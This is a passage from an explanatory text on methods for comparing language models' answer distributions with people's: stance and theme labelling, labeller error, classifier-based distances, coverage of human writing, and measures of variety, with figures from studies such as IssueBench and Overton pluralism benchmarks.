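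The training sets were similar in size, with roughly 1,050 questions for OpinionQA and 870 for *Family Feud*. Yet the distance fell by about 40% on OpinionQA and less than 10% on *Family Feud*. The two distances aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that matching people's answers is harder when the model has to come up with the options itself.

Training on almost any OpinionQA topic improved the match on the others. Training on politics or COVID-19, for example, helped considerably with questions about trust in institutions. But the model became less accurate and less certain on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. Jo suggests that learning to spread probability over option letters interferes with answering questions that have one correct letter.

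Training on *Family Feud* raised the model's accuracy on MMLU but damaged its longer writing. About a third of its short stories ended too early, and its jokes usually stopped before the punchline. These results come from one very small model, so they don't show how common such side effects are.

### Labelling themes and stances

A longer answer can contain several ideas, which makes an answer distribution harder to define. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared people's and language models' answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle the respondent's data. The researchers sorted the content into themes and found that people asked for deletion 29.6% of the time and models 11.1%. The median human answer had 12 words and one theme, while the median model answer had 31 words and four themes.

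When an answer can mention several themes, researchers have to decide whether to count answers or mentions. Suppose each person mentions one theme, and 30% of people mention deletion. Each of a model's answers mentions four themes, and 40% of its answers mention deletion. Deletion then appears in a larger share of the model's answers than people's, but makes up only 10% of the model's mentions, compared with 30% of people's.

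Labelling the overall stance of a text avoids this problem because each text gets one label. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took political issues and writing requests from real conversations with chatbots. They combined 212 issues with 1,000 templates, such as "write a blog about", and gave the neutrally worded prompts to eight models from 2024. A language model then labelled each text on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against, with a separate label for refusals.

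All eight models took similar stances. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between any two models was at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. To compare the models with people, Röttger and colleagues used votes on 20 of the issues from a website. For each issue, they subtracted the share against from the share in favour, which gives a number between −1 and 1. The average gap was about 0.3 between models and Democratic voters and about 0.8 between models and Republican voters.

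If every text were clearly for or against, these gaps would be twice the total variation distance, so the distances would be about 0.15 and 0.4. But many texts were neutral, while the website's voters had to answer yes or no. A model that always writes balanced texts gets the same score, 0, as a group split evenly between two camps. The voters were also volunteers, and writing a blog post for a user is a different task from voting on an issue. The exact distances are therefore less meaningful, but the results are still good evidence that the models' writing leaned towards Democratic positions on these issues.

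Labelling errors can also hide a real gap or create a false one. Suppose a labeller is right 85% of the time, whichever of two stances a text takes. If it labels both the human and the model texts, every measured gap is 70% of its true size, so a distance of 0.4 appears as 0.28. If people choose an option themselves and only the model's texts are labelled, a true yes rate of 90% on both sides appears as 78% for the model, a false distance of 0.12.

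*IssueBench* used the labeller only on the models' texts and checked it against 500 texts that people had labelled. Most of the labeller's errors confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never labelled support as opposition, so the direction of the results is fairly reliable.

Other labelling tasks are harder. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) used GPT-4o and two other models to sort Germans' written explanations of why they take part in surveys. It warns that a model's labels could lead to very different results from human labels. This is a particular concern for answers with little or no content, which are common in real surveys because many respondents lack the time or motivation to write more.

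### Agreement between free text and multiple choice

The voting study by Ahnert and colleagues allows a fairly direct comparison of free text and direct choice. In one condition, models answering as a described voter had to pick a valid option. In another, they wrote a free answer, which the same model then assigned to an option. For groups of voters, the total variation distance from the real votes differed by less than 0.03 between these two conditions. Free text was slightly worse for the American election and slightly better for the two German ones. The free answers were also about as stable as the direct choices when the researchers changed the labels and order of the options.

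Multiple-choice and free-text results agree less when a model can use free text to avoid a choice. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports that, on a test of gender stereotypes, Mistral-7B was the most biased of three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text, where it could decline to pick a man or a woman. Both results are valid, but only the free-text one describes what a user would normally see. Written answers can also differ from the first-token probabilities that many multiple-choice studies use.

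Free-text answers don't always show the extreme uniformity of many multiple-choice results. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025) labelled the stances that people and models took on scenarios of subtle sexism. On average, 78% of people took the most common stance on a scenario. Across three answers per scenario from each model, the figure was 84% for GPT-4 and 73% for the older GPT-3. The models' true consistency may be lower, because the most common stance among three answers always has at least a third of them, so such a small sample tends to overstate consistency.

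### Estimating the distance with a classifier

A researcher can also train a classifier to tell human texts from model texts, as in the census study, instead of choosing categories. If there are equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier has an error rate of (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, so an error rate of 30% means a distance of 0.4. A weaker classifier makes more errors, so the distance calculated from its error rate is too low.

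Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang developed this approach in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers on the sentences themselves, which is difficult because there are so many possible sentences. Hashimoto and his coauthors proved that the best classifier needs only two numbers for each sentence: its probability under the model and its probability among human writers. The first comes directly from the model. To estimate the second, they asked 20 people how typical each sentence was. For Reddit comments, the average rating correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of a sentence's actual frequency.

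They then used a simple classifier that compares each sentence with the 16 sentences closest to it on these two numbers. The table shows the classifier's error rates, converted into distances, for models of the time that wrote news headlines or replied to forum comments. Lower temperatures make a model choose its most likely words more often.

| Task and temperature | Distance using ratings only | Distance using ratings and model probability |
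|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Headlines, 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Forum replies, 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Forum replies, 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

Lowering the temperature moved the models' writing further from people's, even though the two were almost indistinguishable by human ratings alone. The models wrote good sentences but left out many of those that people write, which a human judge can't notice from one sentence at a time. But the method needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

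A classifier can also separate answers by differences that don't matter to the researcher. In the drone survey, the models' answers were so much longer than people's that word count alone would probably identify many of them, even if the models and people had asked for the same things. A researcher interested only in opinions would have to reduce each answer to its stance or themes before classifying it, which brings back the problem of choosing labels.

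### Coverage of human writing

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, ask how much of the range of human writing a model reaches. They convert all the texts into embeddings and set a radius, the median distance from a human text to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. A human text counts as covered if at least one model text lies within that radius:

coverage = covered human texts / all human texts

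In their example, people give four uses for a rope: "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model that suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash covers the first three, so its coverage is 0.75.

The researchers asked five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to list uses for a rope, name ten unrelated words, and write Harry Potter fan fiction. For comparison, they measured how well a second human sample of the same size covered the first.

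| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Fan fiction | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The models mostly gave the common kinds of answer and missed the unusual ones. Nearly all their texts were close to some human text, so strange answers don't explain the low coverage. Combining texts from several models raised coverage, but by less with each model added, and the combined set still covered less than the human sample did.

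On average, the models covered about half as much fan fiction as the second human sample, but this figure fell to 36% with a smaller radius and rose to 70% with a larger one. Coverage also overstates how similar stories are. When two people and two language models judged pairs of neighbouring texts, they found the events clearly similar in only 32% of covered pairs and 11% of uncovered pairs. For uses of a rope, the figures were 77% and 23%.

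The fan fiction passages that the best-performing model missed had fewer familiar characters and places, less dialogue and more characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Romances between men were slightly more common among the missed passages, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues point out that the human authors wrote for a fan community, while the models were asked only for a story of 200 to 250 words. Some of the gap may therefore come from the prompt. The rope results are stronger evidence of a narrow range because people and models did the same task.

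Coverage also ignores how often a model produces each kind of text. One suggestion about lassoing cattle covers every similar human answer, so a model can have high coverage and still get the shares badly wrong. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) measures both coverage and shares. It splits human book reviews into sentences, clusters the sentences by meaning, and compares how often people and models write sentences in each cluster. Some models covered nearly all the clusters but used the rarer ones too seldom, so their distributions still differed from people's. The comparison leaves out sentences that fit no human cluster, so it can miss things only a model would write.

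Researchers can also use coverage to grade a single reply that sets out several opinions, which they can't do with the average divergence. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, used the judgments of 1,208 Americans to measure how many of the public's viewpoints appear in models' answers to 60 questions. The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, out of 1. As Wu and Bodhwani note, such a score is relative to the viewpoints found during data collection. A model gets no credit for a reasonable view that none of the participants held.

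### Variety within and between individuals

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to separate disagreement between people from uncertainty within each person. In an earlier experiment, people had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. Murthy and colleagues gave the same task to models with 7 billion parameters, which answered with six-digit colour codes. Their evaluation function measures how different two colours look, so they didn't need to group the answers.

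For each word, they compared the distance between a person's own two colours with the average distance between different people's colours:

d = average over people of |within-person distance − between-person distance| / √2

Every model scored below the human average of 15.82. Models trained further on human or AI preferences generally scored lower than their counterparts without that training, but only by about 0.5 on average.

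The formula as printed doesn't fully separate disagreement from uncertainty. Suppose two colours are 40 units apart. In one population, half the people always choose the first colour and the other half the second. In another, everyone picks between them at random each time. The average between-person distance is 20 in both. The within-person distance is 0 for everyone in the first population and either 0 or 40 in the second, so d is 14.1 for both. Averaging the within-person distances before subtracting would give 14.1 for the first and 0 for the second. The models' low scores are still informative, because either disagreement or uncertainty would have raised them.

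Murthy and colleagues' other test handles this better. People and models chose which of two animals, or two politicians, was more similar to a third. A statistical model then estimated the probability that a population contained more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored lower, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. Yet the models' simulated people agreed with each other no more often than real people did. Their answers varied largely at random, without the groups of like-minded people found in the human data.

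These models are old and small, but *Narrative Flattening* (2026) also reports that training after the initial text-prediction stage reduces variety in the themes, emotions and style of fiction. To compare style, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which has the same structure as the energy distance and compares the similarity between human and model texts with the similarity within each set. This requires no categories, but the choice of human stories still matters. Emotional intensity was high in 41% of the *New Yorker* material and 23% of the material from a public story website, so a model that moved closer to one could move further from the other.
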